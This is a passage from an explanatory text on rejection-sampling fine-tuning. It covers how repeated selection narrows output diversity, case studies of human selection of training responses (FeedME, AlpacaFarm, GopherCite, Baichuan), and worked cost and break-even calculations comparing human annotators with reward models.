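The rounds that remove bad responses also remove good ones that are slightly less popular. The fitted scores for the four summaries correspond to weights of 4 for A, 2 for C, 1 for B and 0.25 for D. If the model starts by producing each 25% of the time and the selector sees very many candidates, the shares develop as follows:

| Rounds | A | C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
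| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 55% | 28% | 14% | 3% |
| 3 | 88% | 11% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first round, which nearly eliminates D, the candidate with the wrong deadline, and makes C slightly more likely. By the fifth round C has almost disappeared too, even though it is complete and correct and the selector would prefer it to A in one comparison out of three.

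Ferbach and colleagues prove that this continues until only the responses with the highest reward are left, in their original proportions to each other. They tested it on an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and a simulated selector kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the ten classes became steadily more unequal. Human selectors could skew a language model in a similarly indirect way, for example if they find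 short summaries easier to check.

### Mixing in reference data

Developers can slow the loss of diversity by adding reference data to every round, either human-written examples or responses from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues write λ for the number of selected responses per reference response:

$$P_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,P_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,P_{\text{selected}}$$

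They prove that the average of e^r then stays above its starting value in every later round. If half of the training data in the good-and-bad example comes from the starting model, choosing among four candidates raises the good share to 27% in the first round instead of 34%. The share then levels off at about 40% instead of climbing towards 100%. Reference data of the same quality as the starting model's output therefore preserves variety but also limits improvement.

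If selected responses make up less than 1/n of the mix, the model's KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(n − 1)), where λ is the ratio of selected to reference responses, however many rounds follow. With four candidates and one selected response for every five reference responses, the limit is 0.92 nats. This condition may be stricter than stability requires. In the CIFAR-10 test with confidence as the reward, a mix of one third selected images and two thirds real ones kept the class proportions roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

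### Selectors with different preferences

The proof that diversity disappears assumes that every selection follows the same reward. This assumption fails when half of the annotators always prefer a short summary like A and the other half always prefer a long one like C. If A came to make up 90% of the model's responses, a large set of candidates would still nearly always include C. The second group would pick it, so C would return to about half of the training data. A single reward model would not restore this balance, because it gives A and C equal scores.

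Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. Each selection uses one of two rewards, the first with probability q and the second otherwise. They prove that the model can keep both kinds of response indefinitely, and that the first kind's share approaches q as the difference between the two preferences grows. When each reward is constant within each kind, this split is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing gains between parties according to their influence.

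The proof requires that the starting model already produces both kinds of response and that the two kinds don't overlap. All other responses must lose probability in every round, which rules out a compromise response that both groups like fairly well. Each group must also score the other's favourites well below its own. If q = 50% and this gap is 3 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, the first kind's share settles between 47% and 53%. With a 1-point gap, the guaranteed range widens to 21% to 79%. If q = 20%, a 1-point gap doesn't guarantee that the first kind survives.

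Falahati and colleagues also assume very many candidates, which affects whether responses favoured by a minority survive. Suppose two groups of error-free selectors have opposite preferences, and C, the type the minority prefers, has become rare. With n candidates, the fraction of sets containing C is roughly n times C's share of responses, and the minority picks C from each of those sets. C's share in the next round is then about q·n times its present share, where q is now the minority's share of selections, so C dies out if q·n is below 1. With four candidates, a response type that only a fifth of annotators favour would disappear, while with sixteen it would hold steady at about 19%. Larger sets of candidates can thus protect diversity when annotators disagree, although they speed up its loss when everyone shares one preference.

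Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with rewards for different classes. They measured variety by the entropy of the class shares, which is 0 for a single class and 2.30 for ten equal ones. Entropy fell to 0.03 with one preference, but was 1.10 with two equally frequent preferences and 1.69 with five. When one of two preferences governed only 30% of selections, entropy was 0.04, almost as low as with a single preference. The protection was therefore much weaker in practice than the limiting result suggests, at least for minority preferences. They also retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two rewards for different response lengths. The model's response lengths stayed more varied when the target lengths were further apart. This test used text, but the rewards differed only in target length, which is a far simpler difference than those between real annotators.

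### Whether fine-tuning reproduces the selected distribution

All these results assume that the retrained model's distribution equals that of the selected responses. Minimising the SFT loss would achieve this with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution. But developers normally have only one selected response per prompt, which is a single sample from the distribution the model should learn. The model has to generalise from these samples to other prompts.

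Gui and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, for chat prompts and forum summaries. The same reward model picked the best response and judged the final comparison, so by construction the selector made no errors. A model that exactly matched the distribution of selected responses would have beaten the starting model 89% of the time. Ordinary SFT on those responses improved the model only marginally. When they also used the worst of the eight responses, in a loss that combined SFT with a comparison of best and worst, the win rate on chat prompts reached about 85%. The candidates and their scores were therefore enough to produce a large gain, most of which SFT on the selected responses alone did not achieve.

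Sessa and colleagues found a similar weakness in a test on news summaries, again with eight candidates. Training only on the selected responses raised the quantile of the model's own summaries less than did two alternative methods that also scored the model's new outputs during training. Dong and colleagues got better results with RAFT, but these were still below what the theory predicts. Two exact rounds with eight candidates would have matched the starting model's best of 64, but after all their rounds, the trained model's average reward was lower than that of the starting model's best of eight.

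Fine-tuning can also change a model more than the theory predicts. An exact fit to unselected responses would leave the model unchanged, apart from the effect of any change in sampling settings such as temperature. But when Zhang and colleagues trained models on their own unchecked responses, the models improved at programming far more than a change in temperature alone could explain.

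## People choosing the training responses

The most direct method is to have people choose responses and add those to the training set, without training a reward model to imitate their choices. OpenAI built several of its early commercial models this way, although few people outside the company knew it for most of 2022.

### FeedME

In January 2022, OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models and described in a paper how it had trained them with RLHF. Many customers who used text-davinci-001, and later text-davinci-002, through the company's paid interface assumed that these were the models in the paper. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned only in a side note that it had used "a similar but slightly different training method". Late that year, in an index of its models, OpenAI named the method FeedME and described it in one line as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on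 model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI has since removed the index, but an archived copy survives.

By then the misunderstanding had spread into research. One forum essay had attributed text-davinci-002's tendency to be very confident in one outcome when many were possible to RLHF. A correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explains why this had seemed likely: pretraining rewards a model for spreading its probability as widely as the data do, whereas reinforcement learning tends to narrow it. Evidently a model trained by SFT on selected samples could become this narrow too, though the selection may not have been the cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", and if any of those had gone through RLHF, SFT could have copied their narrowness. In a later discussion, *OpenAI lied about SFT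 vs RLHF*, one participant accused the company of lying, while another thought its documentation was merely easy to misread and that it did little to clear up the confusion.

The next model, text-davinci-003, did use reinforcement learning against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares it with text-davinci-002. The newer model could write rhyming poems, which the older one mostly could not, and its summaries were about 65% longer. With four examples in the prompt, it classified 250 Yelp reviews slightly less accurately than the older model (87.2% against 91.6%), but without examples it was far more accurate. Scale supplied OpenAI with human feedback, so it was not a neutral judge. A participant in another forum discussion, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, thought the difference between the two training methods was modest. The models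 may also have differed in their data and starting point, so comparing them is a poor test of FeedME.

The 7-out-of-7 rule is a strict quality threshold, though a demonstration could still cover a prompt whose samples all failed it. OpenAI trained on demonstrations and selected samples together, so the models' success doesn't show how much selection contributed.

### Training on the better of two responses

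Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested a simplified version that they called binary FeedME. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with responses. This model wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better one in each pair. The 16 crowdworkers, selected from 34 applicants, had each agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a qualification test. The researchers then continued SFT on the preferred responses.

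The other methods in the table used the same comparisons to train a reward model. "Expert iteration" is AlpacaFarm's name for one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning using that reward model to select the responses. The win rates show how often people preferred each system's answer to text-davinci-003's across 805 instructions.

| Method | Use of the human choices | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
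| Starting model | None | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | SFT on the winner of each pair | 37.9% |
| Expert iteration | SFT on responses picked by the reward model | 45.7% |
| Best of 1,024 | Reward model picks the answer at the time of use | 50.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward model scores new responses during training | 55.1% |

Training on the preferred responses lowered the model's score by 6.4 points, which is unlikely to be chance because each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. When Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated annotators, binary FeedME didn't help either, scoring 36.6% compared with 36.7% for the starting model.

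There was little to gain from choosing between two responses. If annotators always picked the better one, their picks would beat a fresh response two times in three. Individual annotators in AlpacaFarm agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. If they also picked the better response 66% of the time, regardless of how close the two were in quality, their picks would beat a fresh response only 55% of the time. This accounts for a small gain but not for a loss, which Dubois and colleagues don't explain.

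Binary FeedME also lacks the most useful part of OpenAI's rule, which let labellers exclude both responses by giving neither a 7. Its crowdworkers had to pick a winner even when both responses were poor. The experiment is therefore evidence against training a weak model on the better of two responses, but weaker evidence about training on only the responses that people rate highly.

### Keeping only the good answers

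DeepMind used a rule closer to OpenAI's for GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions and supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that no good training set in this format existed and that paying people to write one would have been expensive. Instead, they gave the original model, Gopher, a few examples in its prompt and had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers. Contractors judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. The researchers kept about 5,000 answers that passed both tests.

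They fine-tuned Gopher on these for only 60 steps, to teach the format while changing the model as little as possible. After this, about 75% of its quotations matched the source exactly, even when the software didn't force it to copy. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, raters found 36% of the fine-tuned model's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 21% when Gopher had only examples in its prompt. But another version without fine-tuning, in which Gopher wrote the answers and a text-matching program found the quotations, reached 42% with eight attempts per question. Each figure has a margin of six or seven points either way.

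The larger gains came later, when a reward model trained on further comparisons picked the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned model, raising the share to 58%. Human selection thus gave Menick and colleagues a usable starting model. They didn't train a model on randomly chosen candidates for comparison, so some of the improvement from 21% to 36% may have come from practice with the format rather than from the contractors' choices.

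### Dividing the work between people and models

*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, sampled responses from several models and filtered them with a reward model or a judge model to leave a set with clear differences in quality. Software then sent each set to annotators who specialised in that type of request. The annotators ranked the responses and rewrote the best one if it fell short of the standard.

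Baichuan used a more detailed procedure to collect preference data. Its three strongest models produced five responses per prompt. Software removed near-duplicates, and a judge model scored the rest. Baichuan dropped prompts whose responses all scored highly or all scored about the same, because ranking those responses would have taught the model little. Annotators ranked the remaining responses, highlighted factual and logical errors, and separately rated helpfulness, fluency and safety. If all the ratings were low, Baichuan sent the prompt to the annotators who rewrote responses.

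Rewriting lets annotators fix an error that appears in every candidate response, which ranking alone can't do. If all four summaries of the tenant's letter wrongly gave the deadline as 24 March, an annotator could choose A and change one word. This takes far less effort than writing a summary, and the prompt stays in the training set. However, Lin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect annotators to produce consistently good responses to requests that need expertise or creativity. For those, they took good texts from public sources and had a model write matching prompts. They don't report results without the human steps, so the gains they measured can only be attributed to the whole procedure.

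A filter that runs before the annotators see the responses can also remove good ones, which the annotators then can't choose. For example, a judge model that scores long answers higher may drop a good short one.

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of using human annotators. They collected answers to 30,000 questions about images and videos from strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had more than 50 annotators score, rank and explain them. Their main reason was that competing answers often differed only in small visual details that the judge models missed. Some questions were also defective. One asked for the length of a side in a geometric figure without giving enough information to calculate it. GPT-4o, as judge, ranked first an answer that tried to calculate it anyway, while the human annotator pointed out that the question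 had no solution.

In other cases every model was wrong, and the annotators supplied a correct answer themselves. When all the answers were equally good, they introduced an error into one to create a rejected response for training. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model and for a variant of DPO, not for SFT on the best responses, so the project is relevant here only to the question of who should judge responses.

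The researchers' test of reward models and judges is circular because it used 170 pairs from the same dataset and treated the annotators' rankings as correct, so no judge model could have outscored the annotators. The examples are more persuasive because a reader can check that the geometry question is missing information. But GPT-4o is much weaker than current models, which may well notice such gaps.

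### Human review in recent projects

In several training reports from 2025 and 2026, developers use people mainly where automatic checks are inadequate. For the first stage of training Qwen3, Alibaba's developers collected problems in mathematics, programming and science, each with a reference answer or test cases. An earlier model, QwQ-32B, wrote several responses to each problem. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), annotators assessed the responses by hand when QwQ-32B kept failing. Human review is sensible here because repeated failure may mean that the problem is too hard, that the reference answer is wrong, or that the software doesn't recognise a correct answer in an unusual form. Alibaba doesn't report how many problems the annotators reviewed. At a later stage, the developers used automatically generated checklists to assess responses to requests such as creative writing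 and role play.

Other developers don't use people to choose responses even when no reliable check exists. *SimCT* (2026) used programs to check the answers in its training data where possible. Mathematics answers without a known solution and code without tests could be wrong and still pass, because they only had to meet rules about form: a final answer in the expected format, no more than 4,096 tokens and no repeated boilerplate.

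People may also inspect a sample of what the automatic selector has approved. For *QUEST* (2026), which trained models to research questions and write reports, annotators audited 200 tasks from the finished SFT dataset. Among the 100 open-ended tasks, they found two unclear tasks, four faulty marking schemes and two faulty reports. Some of the other tasks had over 2,000 lines of checking code and took more than an hour each to inspect, so reviewing the whole dataset this way would have been impractical.

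An audit can show whether a model judge catches bad responses only if the sample contains enough of them. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that four annotators, by majority vote, rated 98 of 100 responses to open-ended requests as high quality, and GPT-5 rated 99 that way. With only two bad responses in the sample, a judge that approved everything would also have come close to the annotators' total. The result supports using that pool of responses but provides little evidence about whether GPT-5 can catch poor ones.

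### Users as selectors

Some products get human selections through ordinary use. Midjourney, for example, shows a user four images, and the user picks one to enlarge or develop further. Even if Midjourney never uses these choices, they can influence other developers' training sets, because people post the images they like and developers collect images from the web.

Users have an advantage over annotators because they know what they wanted. Someone who asked for a quiet harbour at dusk can see which image comes closest, while an annotator has only the words of the request. But a user may choose an image because it is funny or the easiest to edit. A user who likes none of the four images and tries again has rejected the whole set, but a record of choices alone doesn't include that rejection.

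Text is harder for users to judge than images. A user can take in four images in a few seconds but has to read four summaries one by one. Many users also ask for a summary because they don't want to read the original. A tenant who hasn't read the letter might well choose D, which reads as well as A, and not learn that its deadline is wrong until the actual deadline has passed.

### When human selection works well

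One condition these cases suggest for having people choose the training responses is that a good response should be easier to recognise than to write or define in a rule, as it was for GopherCite. A program could check whether a quotation was exact but not whether it supported the answer. A contractor could judge that by reading a few lines.

People often disagree when they judge creative writing. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 responses. Their agreement was 0.23 for craft and 0.04 for originality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Averaging could still reveal a difference in craft, which scored 3.56 when the model received its instructions all at once and 3.10 when it received them in pieces. But when a single annotator chooses the most original of four stories, there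 is no averaging, and another annotator would often choose a different story.

The model also has to produce a good answer some of the time. With examples in its prompt, Gopher gave plausible and supported answers to 21% of the Reddit questions. If every question were equally hard, four candidates would include at least one good answer 60% of the time. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, that would fall to 4%, and annotators would spend nearly all their time reading bad answers. In that case, developers need people to write or correct answers, as they did for the image questions that every model got wrong.

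Human selection suits small training sets, particularly those that teach a format or a way of working rather than a large body of knowledge. GopherCite needed about 5,000 examples to learn to quote. Qwen3's developers kept their first stage small because it was meant to establish basic patterns of reasoning before reinforcement learning. People can review every doubtful case in projects of that size, but they could hardly do so with the million candidates in Patel's example.

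People are most useful when developers have no automatic selector they trust. Developers may trust one for only part of a project. Baichuan's developers found a judge model good enough to use alone for some mathematics and reasoning problems with known answers, but sent other responses to annotators. The quality of available judges also changes over time, so an argument for human selection based on GPT-4o's weaknesses needs to be tested again with each new generation of judges.

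### Answers the annotator cannot check

A long technical answer can meet three of these conditions and still be unsuitable for human selection. Suppose a model writes four proofs of a difficult theorem for a small training set. One proof is correct, and no automatic checker is available. An annotator who can't follow the proofs has to judge them by their length, tone and layout.

In the earlier example, an annotator who was right 75% of the time raised the share of good responses from 20% to 34% with four candidates. An annotator who couldn't tell good responses from bad would leave it at 20%, however many candidates there were. If wrong proofs looked slightly more convincing, so that the annotator preferred the correct one in only 40% of pairs, the share would fall to 15%. The lack of an automatic selector is therefore a reason to use people only if they can tell which responses are good.

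*Hard2Verify* (2025) illustrates what reliable checking requires. Annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, checked model solutions to advanced mathematics problems step by step against official solutions. Three rounds of review followed, and the whole process took over 500 hours. Models tended to begin correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so an annotator who read only the opening would have judged the solutions too favourably.

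Developers can make such answers easier to check. They can give the annotator an official solution, although a judge model may then be able to use it too. The model can also quote its evidence, as GopherCite does, so that the annotator doesn't have to research the subject. But the annotator is then judging whether the source supports the answer, and the source may be wrong. GopherCite did no better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, even though people rated many of its answers there as plausible and supported.

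Developers can also have AI systems check responses, with people supervising. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) found that thoroughly reviewing a single conversation could take extensive research and was often feasible only with AI help. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as annotators under human supervision. With the best procedure tested, the two models disagreed in only 6% of cases, but two models can also make the same mistake. Developers who can find neither an expert nor a dependable aid can leave the prompt out, since SFT would give an unchecked proof the same weight as a verified one.

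## What human selection costs

Annotators who can tell good responses from bad still have to read them all. The cost of that reading is a product of a few quantities:

$$\text{Cost} = R \times M \times a \times w \times (t_p + n\,t_c)$$

R is the number of rounds, M the number of prompts in each round, a the number of annotators who judge each prompt, and w their hourly wage. The bracketed term is the time one annotator spends on one prompt, which is t_p to read the prompt plus t_c for each of the n candidates.

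### A worked budget

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that developers have 10,000 prompts with eight candidates each and pay annotators $30 an hour. An annotator spends half a minute on each candidate, and the time spent reading prompts is negligible. One round then takes 667 hours and costs $20,000, or $2 per training example. With three annotators per prompt, a round costs $60,000, and four such rounds cost $240,000. Those four rounds take 8,000 hours, more than four full-time employees work in a year.

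The least certain input is the assumed half minute per response. At 240 words a minute, an annotator can read only 120 words in that time, and many chat responses are much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult queries. That is about three and a half minutes per answer, including time to read the query, or seven times the assumption. At that speed, the $20,000 round would cost $140,000.

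Cost also rises in proportion to n, while the gain from each extra candidate shrinks. At 25 cents per candidate, going from four candidates to sixteen adds $3 to the cost of each prompt, and going from sixteen to 64 adds another $12 for a smaller improvement. Larger sets are better value when prompts are long, because the annotator reads each prompt only once. If the prompt takes two minutes to read, sixteen candidates cost two and a half times as much as four, rather than four times as much.

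### Break-even with a reward model

Developers could instead pay once for 50,000 pairwise comparisons and train a reward model on them. On the same terms, each pair takes a minute, so the labels take 833 hours and cost $25,000. After that, scoring needs only computing, which is cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a piece of feedback from a leading AI model at under one cent, so even using such a model to grade all 80,000 candidates in a round would cost less than $800.

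For a single round with one annotator per prompt, people are therefore slightly cheaper than the reward model. The reward model overtakes them early in the second round, after 12,500 prompts in total, and by the end of the fourth round human selection has cost $80,000. The wage makes no difference to this break-even point if the same annotators do both jobs. It depends only on the number of pairs and on reading times:

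$$\text{Break-even prompts} = 50{,}000 \times \frac{t_p + 2\,t_c}{t_p + n\,t_c}$$

Human selection would compare better with a reward model under different assumptions. With four candidates instead of eight, the break-even point doubles to 25,000 prompts. It also doubles if each prompt takes two minutes to read, because comparing a pair then takes three minutes and choosing among eight takes six. A small training set may never reach the break-even point. GopherCite needed only about 5,000 examples, and choosing that many would cost $10,000 here. If the reward model needs 50,000 new labels in every round, its cost over four rounds rises to $100,000, which is more than paying one annotator per prompt.

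Other changes favour the reward model. If three annotators judge each prompt but only one judges each pair, the break-even point falls to about 4,200 prompts. Developers who can use an existing reward model save the $25,000. These calculations do not account for a reward model's mistakes.

The two approaches can also share labels. Choosing the best of eight responses implies seven pairwise comparisons, so one round of human selection provides both the SFT examples and 70,000 overlapping comparisons for training a reward model, which could then select responses in later rounds.

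### Why labels go out of date

Human selection has to be paid for again in each round because the updated model writes new candidates. An annotator's earlier choice of summary A over B, C and D remains valid, but it does not rank the new summaries. The old winners keep some value for further training because, in practice, fine-tuning does not make the model's average response as good as they are.

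Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, measured how much it matters whether labelling continues as the model changes. They trained GPT-2 at OpenAI with a reward model and reinforcement learning, so their results apply to rejection sampling mainly through the reward model. Annotators hired through Scale AI saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best. The researchers chose four so that one reading of the prompt would yield several comparisons. If the prompt takes a minute to read and each response takes half a minute, choosing among four takes three minutes and implies three comparisons, whereas three separate pairs would take six minutes.

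Marking up responses also gets more data from each reading. In the study of long answers, annotators who also highlighted passages took only 9% longer than those who only chose the better response. The researchers built an extra synthetic pair from each passage that an annotator disliked, which gave an average of 10.4 pairs per reading. These pairs suit preference training better than SFT, which needs a good response to copy.

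In two simple tasks from Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 had to continue a book excerpt by up to 24 tokens, in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Training with 5,000 four-way choices by annotators was enough, and a model trained with 20,000 did hardly any better. It also made no difference whether the annotators judged only the initial model's text or new text throughout training.

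Summaries of news articles and Reddit posts needed far more labels, up to 60,000, and the timing of labelling did matter for them. When two models had 60,000 labels each, raters preferred the one that had received labels throughout training to the one whose labels were all for the initial model's samples, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. The model with only initial labels often wrote inaccurate summaries, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes its performance as poor. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers warn that runs varied considerably.

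The likely cause is that the reward model had learned to compare the initial model's summaries, but reinforcement learning then produced summaries unlike any the annotators had seen. For example, more than 90% of the sentences in the initial model's summaries were new, whereas the model trained with continuing labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. A reward model used for one round of rejection sampling avoids most of this problem because it scores candidates from the same model that produced its training pairs. The mismatch grows in later rounds, which increases the need for new labels.

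In an earlier version of the experiment, annotators rated responses from 1 to 10, but their standards drifted as the model's output changed. Developers who kept every response rated 8 or more would therefore apply a different threshold in the fourth round than in the first.

### Disagreement between annotators

The budget with three annotators per prompt assumes that one opinion is not enough. How often people agree depends heavily on the task:

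- *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs of responses when annotators could also declare a tie, and compares this with a range of 60–75%.
- In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a detailed protocol for comparing pairs on four criteria. They gave identical labels in 70 cases out of 100, and all three differed in only five.
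- In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, when tossing coins would have given 50%.

Choosing among four responses leaves more room for disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators picked the same response 38% of the time for cheerful continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers agreed just over 60% of the time, so careless annotators explain only part of the disagreement.

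People are also inconsistent with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, but the weak preferences were inconsistent enough that the study tested models only on pairs where someone had called one response much better.

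Repeated labels can correct random errors, but each extra label adds to the cost. If every pair is equally hard, one response is truly better, and annotators make mistakes independently, then two annotators who agree 80% of the time are each right 89% of the time, and two who agree 56% of the time are each right 67% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raises accuracy from 67% to 75%. It would take eleven annotators per pair to reach the 89% that a single annotator achieves on the easier task, where agreement is 80%.

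Developers can save some of this money by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, this takes an average of 2.4 labels per pair and gives the same result as always asking three. This works less well for a choice among eight candidates, because three annotators may pick three different ones and leave no majority.

Hiring more annotators doesn't help if they tend to make the same errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form an opinion only when asked for one, so many labels record no real preference. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors would tend to cancel out as the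 number of labels grew, but when annotators share a bias, paying for more labels makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Crowd work is the cheapest option. Prolific, a platform for recruiting people to online studies, requires customers to pay participants at least $8 an hour and recommends $12 or more. It also charges a fee, which for academic and non-profit customers is a third of that pay. Amazon Mechanical Turk, long a popular source of crowd labels, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Pricing* page, so its prices no longer apply.

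Pay for specialists is several times higher. Mercor, which hires professionals to train and grade AI models, gave its average pay as $86 an hour, with listings from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, *Fortune*). The commercial job board AITraining.jobs calculated a median of $50 from 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). That median covers many kinds of work, including transcription and programming, and people may earn less than the advertised rate.

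At these wages, one round of the worked budget, with a single annotator per prompt, would cost:

| Hourly pay | Half a minute per candidate | Three and a half minutes per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| $12, recommended crowd pay | $8,000 | $56,000 |
| $30, the assumption above | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| $50, median advertised rate | $33,000 | $233,000 |
| $86, Mercor's average | $57,000 | $401,000 |

Experts would probably be judging long technical answers, so the right-hand column is more realistic for them. Having them select answers is still much cheaper than having them write answers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people received $100 an hour to answer specialist questions for OpenAI's use. Each question took about two hours, so each answer cost about $200 in pay. At the same rate, reading eight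 candidates for three and a half minutes each would cost $47, provided that one of the eight was good enough to use.

Some sources give a price per label instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, while *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 for labour alone. Lambert gives $1 or more as the usual price in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. These prices are hard to compare without reading times, since a dollar pays for five minutes at $12 an hour but only 42 seconds at $86. The worked budget's 50 cents per pair is low by current standards. Doubling it would double the cost of both the reward model's labels and human selection, so the break-even point would not change.

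### Recruitment, training and delay

Paying for the labels themselves may be only half the cost of human labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that researchers spent $416 on Prolific to have 5,000 TikTok comments checked for hate speech: $216 for the main labelling, $96 for a test and a pilot, and $104 for the platform's fee. That is 8.3 cents per label, for judging one short comment rather than comparing several responses. In a larger project, the test and pilot would take a smaller share, but the fee would grow with the pay.

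Agencies that recruit experts also take a share. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's contractors receive 60–70% of what its clients pay. If so, an hour for which the contractor is paid $86 costs the client between $123 and $143.

Quality control adds labels that never reach the training set. For Ziegler and colleagues, Scale AI first trained a small group of trusted annotators and collected comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these comparisons into its freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The 5,000 and 60,000 labels exclude both these control questions and the discarded work. The researchers note that in a short project, these extra labels can easily outnumber the ones developers use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks and similar faults, which raises the cost of each usable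 judgment by 18% if the participants were paid for all 972.

Buying from a vendor takes time as well as money. Lambert describes a typical contract with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers discard more of the early batches because the vendor and the annotators are still working out what the instructions mean. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Developers have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, and new customers who aren't well known may wait longer. If the training software isn't ready when the labels arrive, the model may have changed before anyone uses them. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a final model.

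Each round adds to the delay, because annotators can't start on the next set of candidates until the developers have trained the model that generates them. Twenty annotators working 30 hours a week would need more than three weeks for each 2,000-hour round in the worked budget, and about thirteen weeks for all four, not counting the training in between. The same team could label the reward model's 50,000 pairs in ten days, and would only have to do it once.

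Rushing annotators can lower the quality of their labels. Ziegler and colleagues wanted labels to keep pace with training, so Scale AI typically returned them within about 30 minutes. By the time its checks identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. Annotators could also work fast by choosing summaries that copied sentences from the source text, since these are easy to recognise and usually accurate. They preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, although the researchers thought the human ones were better. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that developers should collect labels in large batches and train between them, which leaves time to check each batch. Rejection sampling in rounds already works this way.

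## Reward models and judge models as selectors

Once developers have trained a reward model on a finite set of labels, they can use it to score any number of candidates, so with enough prompts, using the model is cheaper than having humans select.

A reward model estimates which response an annotator would choose. Nobody has labelled the new candidate, so its score depends on how it resembles the responses that annotators compared. If annotators usually chose summaries that gave a deadline, the reward model may score summary D as highly as summary A, even though an annotator who checked D against the tenant's letter would reject it. The estimate is least reliable for responses unlike the labelled ones, and fine-tuning changes the kind of responses the language model writes.

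### Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 Chat is the best-documented early case. Its developers started with SFT on 27,540 examples. They then compared 180 human-written responses with the model's and found that the model's were often as good, which suggested that annotators' time was better spent on comparisons. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen one was. The developers showed only two responses so that the labels would cover a wider range of prompts. At $1 per comparison, the lower end of Lambert's usual price range for 2026, the set would cost about $1.4 million.

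Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since a response can be helpful and still unsafe. The helpfulness model's agreement with annotators depended heavily on how different the two responses were:

| Annotators' rating of the chosen response | Reward model picks the same response |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |
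| All pairs | 63.2% |

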